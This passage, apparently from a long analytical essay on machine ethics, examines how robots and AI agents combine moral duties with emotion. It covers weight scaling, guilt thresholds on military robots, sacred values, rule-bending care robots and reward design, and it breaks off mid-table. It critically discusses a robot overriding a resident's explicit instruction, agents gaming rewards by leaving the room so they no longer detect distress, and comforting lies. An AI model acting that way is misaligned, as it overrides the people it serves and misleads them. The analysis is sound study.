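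A total of 2.1 is harmless in itself if the agent only has to pick the best action, since dividing all three weights by 2.1 leaves the order of the actions unchanged. But the proportions also change. The table gives each term's percentage of the total weight, in the order duties, own goals, feelings:

| Moral weight | As printed | With the remainder divided |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 52 / 48 | 0 / 60 / 40 |
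| 0.4 | 19 / 43 / 38 | 40 / 36 / 24 |
| 0.8 | 47 / 29 / 24 | 80 / 12 / 8 |
| 1 | 67 / 20 / 13 | 100 / 0 / 0 |

With the printed formulas, duties never get more than about two thirds of the weight in this example, however honest the participant is. The optimal weights also matter less for dishonest participants, because both parts receive a large remainder, which makes the difference between their weights relatively small.

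The total could also matter for the criminal-choice study, because participants gave probabilities, and a score built from weights that add up to 2.1 can go above 1. Pontier and colleagues don't explain how they turned expected satisfaction into a predicted probability. The mistake may well be only in the printed text, like the missing absolute-value bars in the emotional-state term, but anyone who rebuilds the system should make sure the weights add up to 1.

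### Equal weights, unequal influence

Even if the three weights add up correctly, they can't be interpreted without knowing the scales of the terms they multiply. The 2012 duty score, with its bonus of 2, ranges from −2.26 to 4.26, a span of 6.52, while the emotional-state term ranges from 0 to 1. If both terms have a weight of 1, the largest possible difference in duty score counts 6.52 times as much as the largest possible difference in emotional state.

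Take the patient who refuses a life-saving antibiotic for religious reasons. Accepting his refusal has a duty score of 1.74, and trying again has 0.76. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot expects to feel somewhat worse if it accepts, so the emotional-state terms are 0.4 and 0.6. With equal weights of 1, the robot accepts:

$$\text{accept}=1.74+0.4=2.14$$

$$\text{try again}=0.76+0.6=1.36$$

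Now suppose a tidy-minded programmer rescales the duty score so that it also runs from 0 to 1, by adding 2.26 and dividing by 6.52. The two duty scores become 0.61 and 0.46. They are still in the same order, and the weights are still equal, but the choice has changed:

$$\text{accept}=0.61+0.4=1.01$$

$$\text{try again}=0.46+0.6=1.06$$

Adding 2.26 doesn't change which action is chosen, because it raises every action's score by the same amount. But dividing by 6.52 has the same effect on the choice as leaving the duty scores alone and multiplying the weight on feelings by 6.52.

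Pontier and colleagues describe no step that puts the three terms on a common scale. The range of the duty score also depends on the number of duties. Their 2014 text lists justice as a fourth and least important duty but doesn't specify its weight. A weight of 0.3 would raise the highest possible duty score by 0.3 and reduce the lowest by the same amount. Duties could then have more influence relative to feelings even if $w_{\text{mor}}$ stayed the same.

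When researchers fit all the weights freely, the weights adjust to the scale of the scores. If they divided every duty score by 6.52, the fitted moral weight would be 6.52 times as large and the predictions would stay the same. But that weight would not carry over to a program with a different scale, and its size would not show that people care a great deal about duty. In the criminal-choice study, the moral weight depended on a questionnaire, so the scale could affect the predictions as well.

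A designer can make the weights easier to judge by working out how much of one factor offsets a loss in another. With weights of 1 on the original scales, moving the robot's emotional state from its worst level to its best adds 1 point, and moving an action from fully against the patient's good to fully serving it adds 2 × 0.52 = 1.04. The robot's mood would therefore count almost as much as the whole duty of beneficence. I suspect many people who would accept "equal weights" would object to that.

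### Comparing scores from different moral theories

Philosophers face a very similar problem in the theory of moral uncertainty, which asks what people should do when they are unsure which moral theory is true. One answer copies the formula for expected utility, with $p_i$ as the probability that theory $i$ is true and $V_i(A)$ as the value of action $A$ according to that theory:

$$V(A)=\sum_i p_i\,V_i(A)$$

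Suppose someone on the footbridge thinks there is a 50% chance that only the number of deaths matters and a 50% chance that pushing the man would violate his rights. Pushing is better by four lives on the first theory and worse by some amount $R$ on the second. Under the formula, pushing is the better choice if $R$ is less than 4, but there is no reason for a theory of rights to measure violations in lives, so it doesn't give a value for $R$.

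The philosophers William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord defend a fix called variance normalization. It divides each theory's values by their standard deviation, which measures how widely they are spread over a set of options. Every theory then has the same spread, so none gains influence just because its numbers are bigger. The standard deviation takes every value into account, while the range, which the programmer used, depends only on the highest and lowest values.

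One could treat duties and feelings in the same way. The twelve duty scores in the six medical cases have a standard deviation of about 0.84. If the emotional-state terms for the same twelve options had a standard deviation of 0.25, the religious patient's case would come out as:

$$\text{accept}=\frac{1.74}{0.84}+\frac{0.4}{0.25}=3.67$$

$$\text{try again}=\frac{0.76}{0.84}+\frac{0.6}{0.25}=3.30$$

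The robot accepts his refusal again. So two reasonable ways of putting the terms on a common scale lead to opposite decisions with the same equal weights.

The bonus for fully autonomous patients can also weaken duties in cases it doesn't cover. It applies to only two of the twelve options, but it raises the standard deviation from about 0.41 to 0.84. For the patient with an irrational fear of medicines, whose refusal never earns the bonus, trying again beats accepting by 1.52 on duties. With the bonus in the system, the robot would give up on him if accepting had an advantage of more than 0.45 on the emotional-state term. Without the bonus, that advantage would have to be more than about 0.93.

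The result also depends on which options are used to calculate the average and standard deviation. If the program used only the two options it was choosing between, each term's higher-scoring option would always be one standard deviation above the average and the other one below, no matter how far apart they were originally. Whenever duties and feelings disagreed, the term with the larger weight would win. If that term was feelings, slight unease could outweigh a patient's life. A designer therefore needs a broad set of cases, and has to defend the choice of cases as well as the weights.

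In moral uncertainty, the weight on a theory is the probability that it is true, and it seems fair for equally probable theories to have equal influence, but the weight on a robot's feelings is not a probability. Normalization can make "equal influence" precise, but it doesn't justify giving the robot's expected discomfort as much influence as its duties, or any at all.

### A good fit does not justify a weight

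Fitting the weights to behaviour doesn't supply that reason either, and it may not show what the weighted term stands for. *The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making* (van Baar, Chang and Sanfey, 2019) studied a modified version of the trust game. In the basic game, one player gives money to a second player, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to return. Some people return money because they don't want to let the first player down (guilt aversion), and others because they dislike unequal shares (inequity aversion).

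Suppose the first player hands over 10 euros, which become 40, and expects half of that back. A guilt-averse person and a fairness-minded person would both return 20, so a model with a weight on guilt and a model with a weight on fairness would fit this choice equally well. Van Baar and his co-authors found markedly different patterns in brain scans for the two strategies, even when they led to the same choices. The choices can differ if the first player wrongly believes that the 10 euros became only 20, and so expects 10 back. The guilt-averse person can then return 10 without feeling guilty, while the fairness-minded person still returns 20. A designer who had put the wrong term in the program would discover the mistake only in a situation like this.

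Even a model that has the right terms and predicts perfectly may need a low moral weight to predict that a man will commit insurance fraud. That weight would be unsuitable for a program that advises him. Pontier and colleagues hope that a moral reasoner could become the "better half" of a potential offender and keep him from committing the crime. Such a program would need two sets of weights, one to predict what he is about to do and another to judge whether he should do it. The criminal-choice study can help set the first, but setting the second requires a moral argument.

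## Emotion that switches or restricts rules

A designer who cannot justify a weight for feelings may decide not to add them to duty scores. A combination rule, the procedure that turns duty scores and affect into one choice, can instead use affect to remove actions from consideration, determine which moral rules apply, or suggest actions to check against the rules.

### Adding, filtering and ranking

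Suppose a care robot is attached to one patient, and five other patients in the next room need help. The robot can stay with its patient, go to the five, or stay and tell the five over the intercom that somebody is on the way, which is a lie. The scores are invented:

| Action | Duty score | Affect | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay with the patient | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Help the five | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
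| Lie and stay | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

The lie has a higher duty score than staying openly because it calms the five, and this robot's list of duties leaves out honesty.

If the robot adds the two scores with equal weights, it chooses the lie. No positive weights would make it stay without lying, because the lie scores 0.1 higher on both. If the weights add up to 1 and the weight on duty is above about 0.64, the robot goes to the five instead.

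A filter first removes every action that breaks a constraint. If the constraint is "never lie", two actions remain, and staying has the higher equal-weight sum, 0.60 to 0.55. The filter rules out lying but does not help the five, and the choice between the remaining actions still depends on the weights and scales of the two scores.

A strict ranking compares duty scores first and uses affect only to break ties. It sends the robot to the five. Rescaling the duty scores cannot change the choice, because only their order counts. But affect hardly ever matters, since two duty scores are rarely exactly equal. A strict ranking doesn't forbid lying either. If the door to the next room jammed, the robot would lie, because lying would have the higher duty score (0.4 against 0.3).

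A designer could treat duty scores that differ by 0.1 or less as tied and use affect to break the tie, but this can make the robot's preferences circular. Suppose actions A, B and C have duty scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and affect scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. B beats A and C beats B on affect, but A beats C on duty.

The constraints in a filter can also conflict. If the designer adds "never leave your own patient" and "never leave five people without help" to the ban on lying, the three rules exclude all three actions, and the robot needs a further rule to decide what to do.

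### Guilt that takes weapons away

Emotion can also create constraints while a robot is working. In *An ethical adaptor*, Arkin and Ulam (2009) gave a simulated military robot a guilt variable that restricts what the robot may do as guilt rises. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner set out the formula and describe a test.

The robot also has an "ethical governor", which checks every planned attack against constraints based on the laws of war and the rules of engagement. In one simulation, an unmanned aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it may attack. The cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocks the attack. The robot may attack only if at least one rule requires it and no rule prohibits it. The prohibitions apply only to attacks, so the robot is always permitted to hold its fire.

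Guilt comes in after an attack. The robot compares the damage it observes with the damage it predicted. If the excess is larger than a set margin, the robot adds this amount to its guilt:

$$\text{Guilt}_{ij}=a_j(\beta_j-\theta_i),\qquad \beta_j=\sum_k\sigma_k\beta_{jk}+\tau$$

Here $\beta_{jk}$ is the amount of harm of kind $k$ in situation $j$, $\sigma_k$ is the weight of that kind of harm, $\tau$ is an adjustment from the operator, and $\theta_i$ is the guilt threshold of robot $i$. The factor $a_j$ runs from 0 to 1 and is smaller for more important missions, so the same harm produces less guilt. Arkin and his co-authors adapted the formula from a psychological model of how likely a person is to feel guilty.

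In the test, the weights were:

| Kind of harm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | Infinite |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's importance allows | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target's importance allows | 25 |

An unmanned helicopter with guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun patrols two zones on a mission of medium importance. It bombs an enemy unit after predicting no harm to civilians, but the bomb kills two noncombatants and badly damages a building. The robot counts one step of excess casualties and one step of excess damage:

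$$0.75\,(2\times 1+1\times 50+1\times 25)=57.75$$

Each class of weapon has its own guilt threshold, and the most destructive weapons have the lowest. The robot's guilt of 57.75 is above the threshold for bombs, so it can no longer use them. In the other zone it has to use missiles, and it again kills more noncombatants than it predicted. Its guilt reaches the maximum of 100, and it can't use any weapon until an operator overrides the restriction or people review the mission afterwards. It can still do reconnaissance.

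Arkin and colleagues chose these numbers arbitrarily, as a demonstration. A programmer who copies the formula would need to fix two problems. First, the full sum also includes zero friendly casualties multiplied by infinity, which standard computer arithmetic turns into "not a number". The test for whether guilt is above 100 would then always be false, so the robot would keep its weapons. Second, the formula gives a negative amount when $\beta_j$ is below $\theta_i$, although guilt is only supposed to rise.

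Most of the robot's guilt comes from its bad predictions. The two deaths add only 1.5 of the 57.75 points. If the robot had predicted all the harm correctly and the governor had accepted it, the robot's guilt would not have risen. The guilt also depends heavily on the importance of the mission. On a mission of low importance, the same attack would add 77 points, and a repeat would disarm the robot completely. On a mission of high importance, it would add 38.5, so the robot could make the same mistake three times before it lost all its weapons.

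The adaptor bases guilt only on harm the robot has already done, whereas Moral Coppélia compares actions by the guilt expected from each. Between the adaptor's thresholds, guilt has no effect on which action the robot chooses, but someone has to set those thresholds.

Guilt also never falls during a mission unless an operator steps in, so the restriction can only tighten. This is a reasonable precaution for weapons, because a robot that keeps misjudging the damage should probably stop shooting. But Arkin and Ulam thought the method could extend to elder care, and Arkin, in *Moral Emotions for Robots*, hoped to add compassion and empathy for that purpose. A care robot can do serious harm by doing nothing. Suppose it gains guilt whenever it bruises somebody while lifting them, and after three bruises it may no longer lift anyone. In the fire, it could not carry out its own patient or the strangers.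 The designer could add an exception for emergencies, but would then have to specify how much danger justifies it.

### Emotions that choose the moral theory

The adaptor leaves the robot's moral rules as they are. Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019), in *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (human-robot interaction), proposed a robot whose emotions would also decide which moral theory it follows. When utilitarianism, Kant's ethics and Ross's list of duties gave conflicting recommendations, moral emotions such as empathy, guilt and shame would determine which one prevailed. *Kantian one day, Consequentialist the next*, a short summary of the project, justifies this design on the grounds that philosophers do not agree on a correct moral theory and that a robot able to draw on several may cope better with unfamiliar situations.

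Both planned test settings involve deception. In one, a robot plays a game with a child and can lose on purpose. In the other, it helps an older person practise sorting pills, and deceiving them could make the task less frustrating but also less safe.

Arkin and his co-authors planned to describe such situations to between 100 and 200 members of the public and ask what they would do. Ethics experts would say what each of the three theories recommends. The robot would store the answers as cases and make choices by looking for a similar case, rather than by working out what Kant or Ross would say. The researchers would then check its choices against both the experts' consensus and ordinary people's behaviour.

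The formula for empathy has the same form as the one for guilt, $a_j(\beta_j-\theta_i)$. The 2019 paper doesn't specify which emotion should favour which theory, so this example uses an invented rule: the robot follows utilitarianism if its empathy is above 0.5, and Kant otherwise. Suppose a child is about to lose a third game in a row, with $\beta_j = 1$ and $a_j = 0.8$. If the robot's threshold $\theta_i$ is 0.3, its empathy is 0.56 and it loses on purpose to cheer the child up. If its threshold is 0.4, its empathy is 0.48 and it plays to win, because losing on purpose would be a deception.

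A robot like this could change its ethics with its mood. Arkin and colleagues point out that the same situation can evoke different emotions at different times, depending for example on how patient a parent is that day, and they want the robot to take this into account. That makes sense in a model that predicts what parents do, but it is hard to defend in a robot that is supposed to choose well, since being in a patient mood is no evidence that utilitarianism is true. The consequences would be minor in a board game, but a robot in a sympathetic mood might also tell someone that she had sorted the pills correctly when she hadn't.

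The proposal also considers the emotions of the people the robot is with, which seem more relevant than the robot's own. A child's distress is a good reason to be gentle, but utilitarianism and Ross's duty to promote the general good already take distress into account. A robot following either could respond to distress without using it to choose between theories. If distress did determine the choice, a child could learn that crying makes the robot lose. The robot might also make a promise while following Kant and break it an hour later, after its empathy had risen and it had switched theories.

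### Values that stop the counting

Psychologists call a value "sacred" or "protected" if people refuse to trade it for anything else, whatever the consequences. People often get angry when someone challenges such a value. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) builds the refusal to trade into MoralDM, a program that predicts moral choices. MoralDM stores a list of sacred values and becomes less sensitive to quantities when a case involves one of them, though it has no variable for anger.

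One of its test cases is about a convoy taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Diverting the convoy to a second camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Participants in the original experiment tended not to divert it.

MoralDM gives diverting the convoy a utility of 1,000 − 100 = 900, and leaving it alone a utility of −900. It then checks whether the two utilities $A$ and $B$ are "close":

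$$|A-B|\le k\cdot\max(|A|,|B|)$$

$k$ runs from 0 to 1, and a higher $k$ makes the program less sensitive to quantity. If the case involves a sacred value and the utilities are close, the program picks the option that doesn't violate the value. Otherwise it picks the option with the higher utility. According to Dehghani and his co-authors, the sacred value in the convoy case raises $k$ from 0 to 1, so the two utilities count as close and the program leaves the convoy alone.

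The printed formulas do not produce this result. The utilities differ by 1,800 and the larger absolute value is 900, so $k$ would have to be at least 2. The formula for the increase in $k$ also gives 0 here instead of 1. The program presumably worked differently.

A designer could repair the comparison by counting only deaths, which are 100 if the convoy changes course and 1,000 if it doesn't. These count as close when $k$ is at least 0.9. The program would then act only if inaction would kill more than $1/(1-k)$ times as many people as action. With a $k$ of 0.95, the threshold is 20 times as many, so the program would let 2,000 people die rather than cause 100 deaths, but would act to save 2,001. With a $k$ of 1, no number of deaths would be enough to make the program act, so the sacred value would be a true constraint.

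The program adjusts $k$ for sacred values and also for whether an action is directed at the threat or at a victim. In *MoralDM*, Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008) give the example of a bomb that is about to kill nine guests in a restaurant. Somebody could throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one guest, or throw one guest onto the bomb. The program makes the distinction because people were more willing to throw the bomb. Both papers say that it uses low sensitivity to quantity for actions directed at the threat. That looks like a slip, because people are more willing to trade lives in those cases.

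MoralDM made the same choice as most people in all eight scenarios of one test and in 11 of 12 in another. In the larger test, its rules alone handled only eight scenarios. For example, MoralDM could not infer from them that land might be a sacred value for Israelis. In three of the other four scenarios, it reached the majority's choice by comparing the scenario with ones it had already solved.

The smaller test doesn't show whether MoralDM goes back to comparing totals when people do. Dehghani and colleagues report that all eight scenarios involved sacred values, and that people chose the option with the worse total in each. A program that always did the opposite of what a utilitarian would do would also get eight out of eight.

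The program prefers inaction when a sacred value is at stake, so it still has an option if every action would violate one. But this only works if inaction violates no sacred value. If "never abandon a patient" were also a sacred value, the care robot in the fire would violate it by going to either room or by staying in the corridor. The program would then be unable to follow its rule, which is to pick the option that violates no sacred value.

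### Feelings as proposals and rules as objections

MoralDM starts with a list of options, whereas a person in a burning building first has to think of them. In LIDA, a general model of human thinking that is also meant to control software and robots, feelings play a part in thinking of options. Wallach, Franklin and Allen (2010) explain in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* how LIDA could make moral decisions, although they had implemented only parts of it.

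In LIDA, many small processes compete to bring information to the agent's attention. Feelings strengthen the information they are linked to, which makes it more likely to win. The winning information becomes available to the whole system and influences the next action. In humans, this cycle is thought to repeat five to ten times a second. Most decisions take a single cycle, but an unfamiliar problem can start a longer process, much like an argument with oneself.

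Wallach and colleagues use the example of someone who has learned to use Photoshop at work and feels the urge to copy it onto a home computer:

1. A process called a proposer brings the idea of copying the program to attention, and a timer starts.
2. Copying is linked to stealing in the agent's memory, so the idea calls up the rule "thou shalt not steal".
3. An objector brings this rule to attention, which stops and resets the timer.
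4. A supporter brings up the point that the program would mostly serve the company's own work, and the timer starts again.
5. If the timer runs out before another objection, the agent copies the program, unless some emergency intervenes.

To keep the debate from going on forever, the model weakens each proposer, supporter and objector every time it wins attention, and shortens the timer with each restart. Wallach and his co-authors also wanted a supervising process that could end the debate, but they had not implemented it.

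A moral rule in LIDA can therefore weaken until it no longer stops a proposal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the urge to copy starts with a strength of 1.0 and the rule against stealing with 0.8. Each needs a strength of at least 0.5 to win attention and loses 0.1 whenever it does. The rule can stop the proposal four times, at strengths of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. When the proposal comes back a fifth time, at 0.6, the rule is too weak to win attention, and the agent copies the program without having answered the rule's objection. With a weaker urge, the rule would have outlasted the proposal. Wallach and colleagues expect that strong rules will often do this and force the agent to think of something better. But they acknowledge that such an agent may act on strong impulses without considering other people, and they call the model "morally neutral".

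An approaching deadline makes this worse by shortening the timer further, so that the agent decides in time. In the smoke, the robot's attachment would quickly make it think of going to its own patient. The timer might run out before the five strangers came to its attention, so the rule based on counting lives would have the least influence in an emergency.

If the agent applies a rule often enough in similar situations, LIDA links the rule to negative feelings, which stop the proposal from coming up. For example, someone who has often refused to copy software no longer has to think about it. The rule has become an aversion, much like the stored values in Cushman's model-free system. A care robot that has never been in a fire would have no such aversion to leaving five people behind, unless its designers had trained it in simulated fires.

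### Breaking a rule for someone's good

A rule that nothing can override may cause harm in a situation its author did not foresee. *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment* (2023), a preprint, describes a simulated robot that can break a rule for somebody's benefit. The robot follows an elderly resident around the house and records her daily activities. She tells it not to follow her into the bathroom. She usually stays there for about 10 minutes, with a standard deviation of 5, but this time she doesn't come out.

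The robot can wait outside, go in, or go to its charging station. One of its rules forbids it to enter a room after the resident has told it to stay out. The governor checks each action in several steps:

- It notes which rules the action would break.
- It calculates how the action affects the resident's autonomy and well-being, and whether the robot stays available to her.
- It looks up the three most similar cases in a store of expert opinions, which an experienced care worker had checked.
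- It compares the action with the robot's "character", a set of priorities from 1 to 10. In the simulation, well-being had 9, and autonomy and availability each had 3.

It strongly favours breaking a rule only if the expert opinions and the robot's character both support doing so. The design contains no emotion, but its priority on well-being has some of the effect that concern for the resident would have in a person. That priority can outweigh her explicit instruction, which the autonomy bonus in Pontier and Hoorn's program would have strongly protected.

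The study compared this rule-bending robot with one that always obeyed its rules and one that added up the three values. When the resident did not come out, the obedient robot waited outside, the robot that added up values went in only after a long time, and the rule-bending robot went in after about 15 minutes. When the battery was low, the robot that added up values left her as soon as it needed to recharge. The rule-bending robot stayed as long as it could, then recharged and went to check on her.

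The rule-bending robot did worse when the resident was fine and simply took 20 minutes in the bathroom. It walked in on her unnecessarily, while the other two robots left her alone. If the length of her visits followed a normal distribution, about 16% would last more than 15 minutes, so at six visits a day the robot would walk in about once a day. It can't distinguish a long bath from a fall from outside the door, so better rules for bending would not remove the problem. Letting the robot knock would probably help more.

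A designer could combine this governor with attachment by raising the priority of well-being as the bond grows. The robot would then break more rules for the person it was closest to, but also intrude on her the most.

Rule-bending could also allow the lie that the filter blocked in the first example, where the robot would have told the five patients that somebody was on the way. Suppose the experts whose opinions are stored approved of similar comforting lies, and the robot's character ranks well-being far above honesty. The governor would then permit the lie, and an equal-weight sum would choose it again, with a score of 0.70. Before allowing this, a designer would need to check that the stored cases include people who waited for help that never came.

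## Agents that learn from reward, and language models

The rule-bending robot follows steps that somebody wrote for it. An agent trained by reinforcement learning works out its own behaviour from the rewards it receives, and a designer can put affect into those rewards. If $r_t$ is the reward for the task at step $t$, $e_t$ is an emotional reward and $w$ is its weight, the agent learns to maximise the expected value of:

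$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(r_t+w\,e_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

This looks like the programmed sum of duties and feelings in Moral Coppélia, but here the emotional reward can accumulate over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a care robot receives a reward of 1 for each life it saves and 0.01 for each step it spends with its patient. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, staying with the patient indefinitely is worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, the same as saving one life. If $\gamma$ is 0.999, it is worth 10. A designer who raised $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 to improve the robot's battery planning would also make staying with the patient ten times as valuable.

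The robot also does not use the reward after training. It follows a policy, which maps situations to actions and may not reflect the reward accurately in situations that were rare in training.

### Emotions that enforce a queue

Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2021), in *Noe*, treated emotions as internal rewards in a simulated society. Its 400 agents travel between their homes and a grocery store that serves eight customers at a time. An agent loses a point of health at every step, restores its health by eating, and dies if it reaches zero. The society has one norm, which is to queue. Each agent repeats the same loop:

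1. It observes its surroundings, including the emotions that nearby agents express.
2. It picks a goal, which is to get food if its health is below 80% and to wander otherwise.
3. It estimates the result of each possible action and picks the best. If the norm applies, the emotions around it amplify these estimates.
4. It acts, and gets a positive emotion for keeping the norm or a negative one for breaking it.
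5. It sees what the others did, and expresses a positive or negative emotion towards them.

The agent receives an internal reward of 1 for keeping the norm and −1 for breaking it, while death carries a penalty of 500. If these numbers were simply added, jumping the queue would give a higher expected reward whenever it lowered the risk of death by more than 2/500, or 0.4 percentage points. Emotions this weak can only change the agent's choice when it is in very little danger.

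As printed, the amplifier in step 3 multiplies the value of every action that the norm covers by the same number, so a positive amplifier doesn't change which of those actions is best. The accompanying text describes agents that overestimate bad outcomes when in a negative emotional state, so the amplifier should probably apply only to bad outcomes.

Tzeng and colleagues compared their agents with three other societies, running each simulation ten times for 3,000 steps:

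| Society | Norm kept | Deaths | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | always | 55.3 | 8.95 |
| Jumps the queue when it can't get food | 22% | 81.6 | 5.45 |
| Learns from sanctions, without emotions | 88% | 169.3 | 2.55 |
| Noe | 99% | 54.0 | 8.95 |

The Noe agents settled into queueing after about 100 steps, while the agents that learned from sanctions alone took about 1,500. But the two groups differ in more than emotion. Noe agents also estimate what will happen if they keep or break the norm, whereas the sanctioned agents ignored severe consequences, and many died waiting in the queue. The survivors had short waits, probably because there were fewer of them. To isolate the effect of emotion, the study would have needed agents that estimate consequences but have no emotions.

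Waiting times are identical in the emotional and obedient societies, and deaths differ by about one in 400, so the emotions mainly made free agents obedient. Emotion and rule always favor the same action in this simulation. No agent has a starving friend further back in the line, so the simulation doesn't test what happens when an attachment conflicts with the norm.

### Rewards for another's welfare

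In an empathic reward design, the agent values another's state as if it were its own. One way to do this is to calculate the reward the agent would get if it were in the other's place:

$$r=(1-\beta)\,r_{\text{own}}(s)+\beta\,r_{\text{own}}(s')$$

Here $s$ is the present situation, $s'$ is the same situation with the two swapped, and $\beta$ is the weight on the other. The designer doesn't have to write down what is good for people, because the agent uses what it has learned about what is good for itself.

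This works only as far as the robot and its patient have similar needs. A robot that has learned to avoid water would keep its patient out of the bath, and one that values a full battery might bring her to the charging station. The learned utilities in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model avoid this problem by counting each person's own welfare, but someone then has to measure that welfare. If the robot estimates it from cries and grimaces, it could learn to raise its reward by leaving the room so that it no longer detects them.

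If $\beta$ is the same for everyone, the reward includes empathy but no attachment. To add attachment, the designer would give each person a separate $\beta$ that grows with the robot's bond to them. Each $\beta$ would then act much like a closeness weight.

### Ranked norms instead of one reward

A designer can also keep moral considerations out of the task reward and score them separately. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does this in 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. The agent can walk, pull levers and push people, animals or other robots. For the task reward, it earns 100 for reaching a goal square, loses 1 at every step, and loses 100 if a trolley hits it.

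A separate list ranks the moral norms. Each norm gets a score from 0 to 1 for how well the agent keeps it, and the overall score is a weighted average. The lowest of the $k$ norms has a weight of 1, and the weights of the others follow from:

$$w_{i-1}=\frac{1}{\beta}\left(1+\sum_{j=i}^{k}w_j\right)$$

In this formula, $\beta$ is the smallest difference in a norm's score that should count. If $\beta$ is 0.01, the higher of two norms has a weight of 200 and the lower a weight of 1, and a third norm ranked above them would have a weight of 20,200. The weighted sum behaves like a strict ranking, because an improvement of 0.01 on a higher norm outweighs all the norms below it.

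In one world, a trolley is about to kill five people. The agent can divert it towards three others, push one person in front of it, or do nothing. The scores for the two possible rankings are:

| Action | Personal harm ranked first | Number of deaths ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Push one person | 0.004 | 0.796 |
| Divert the trolley, so that three die | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Do nothing, so that five die | 0.995 | 0.005 |

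If avoiding personal harm comes first, saving two more lives raises the score by only 0.002, so a score can be close to 1 even when some deaths were avoidable.

Rosen and colleagues trained four kinds of agent and compared them with one that moved at random. The first learned only from the task reward. In the standard switch case, with a ranking based on the number of victims, it scored 0.037, well below the random agent's 0.297. It scored below the random agent in 12 of the 14 reported combinations of ranking and scenario, presumably because it had learned to walk to its goal while the trolley kept going.

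The most successful agent had a penalty for broken norms subtracted from its reward. It scored between 0.786 and 0.996 and came first in all 14 combinations. Its best score is less impressive given that the random agent scored 0.955 in the same test. The ranking there puts avoiding personal harm near the top, and an agent that moves at random probably doesn't push people very often. An agent trained to keep the penalty below a fixed limit scored only 0.849.

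Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark leaves out emotion. Two of its four rankings still draw on the dual-process theory of moral judgement and put avoiding personal harm above reducing the number of victims. Greene and his co-authors explained this priority as an emotional response to pushing somebody, but the benchmark represents it as a high-ranking rule.

Attachment would be harder to convert into a ranked norm. Suppose a designer adds the norm "never leave your own patient". If it ranks above reducing deaths, the robot stays with its patient no matter how many strangers are in the other room. If it ranks below, it does little more than break ties. A closeness weight can easily make the patient count for as much as three strangers, but no position in the ranking can do this.

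### Training a language model on a moral payoff

Language models learn from text, so a designer can train one on worked examples of the choices a formula recommends. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, did this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Their formula combines the agent's own payoff with the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does:

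$$U=(1-\kappa)\,(\text{own payoff})+\kappa\,(\text{own payoff if everyone acted alike})$$

The training examples all came from a two-player game. The first player cooperates or defects, and the second player sees that choice before choosing between the same two options. In one example, each player gets 81 if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other gets 34. The agent is equally likely to play either role.

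Compare two strategies that cooperate when moving first and answer defection with defection. One returns the other player's cooperation and the other betrays it. Lu and colleagues assumed that opponents behave like the people in an earlier experiment, who cooperated in about 30% of cases when they moved first. Against such opponents, returning cooperation earns 49.7 on average and betraying it earns 51.2. If everyone played the same way, returning it would earn 81, while betraying it would earn 90 half the time and 34 the other half, or 62 on average. With $\kappa$ at 0.5:

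$$\text{return}=0.5(49.7)+0.5(81)=65.3$$

$$\text{betray}=0.5(51.2)+0.5(62)=56.6$$

Returning cooperation wins as soon as $\kappa$ is above about 0.07.

The second term is a rule-like test in the spirit of Kant, and the formula contains no affect. The term depends on what would happen to the agent if the other player copied it, whereas an empathic reward depends on what it would be like to be in the other player's position.

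Lu and colleagues trained one agent with $\kappa$ at 0 and another with $\kappa$ at 0.5, using 400 solved games for each. The solutions included the reasoning as well as the answer. They then tested each agent in 50 sessions, with six different sets of payoffs:

| Cooperates | People | GPT-4o | Trained with $\kappa=0$ | Trained with $\kappa=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When moving first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
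| After cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| After defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |

The untrained model cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs. The agent trained with $\kappa$ at 0.5 always returned cooperation in five versions of the game, but did so only 32% of the time in the sixth. In that version, mutual cooperation paid 45, while players would average (90 + 10)/2 = 50 if everyone betrayed, so the formula gives the agent no reason to cooperate.

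The training was only partly successful. The agent with $\kappa$ at 0 always cooperated when it moved first, even though its stated beliefs about the other player made this a mistake. Describing the two kinds of preference in the prompt did not produce consistent behaviour either. Without extra training, GPT-4o was generous, but OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini behaved almost entirely selfishly.

Lu and colleagues also estimated the weights that best explain the agents' choices. They estimated $\kappa$ at 0.41 for the agent trained with $\kappa = 0.5$, and at 0.17 for the agent trained with $\kappa = 0$. Their fitted formula has another weight, labelled "guilt", which measures dislike of ending up with more than the other player. Neither training formula has such a term, but the estimates were 0.44 and 0.22 respectively, compared with 0.61 for the untrained model. Lu and colleagues stress that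 these numbers summarise behaviour and don't reveal how the model computes its answers. A "guilt" estimate of 0.44 therefore doesn't show that the agent has a guilt variable.

### When the passenger is family

The same study also varied a relationship. Each agent imagined riding in a self-driving car that had to sacrifice either its passengers or 20 pedestrians. The other passenger was a family member or a coworker. The agent then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was to buy a car that always saves the most lives. These are the averages over 200 sessions:

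| | With a family member | With a coworker |
|---|---|---|
| People (approximate) | 27 | 36.5 |
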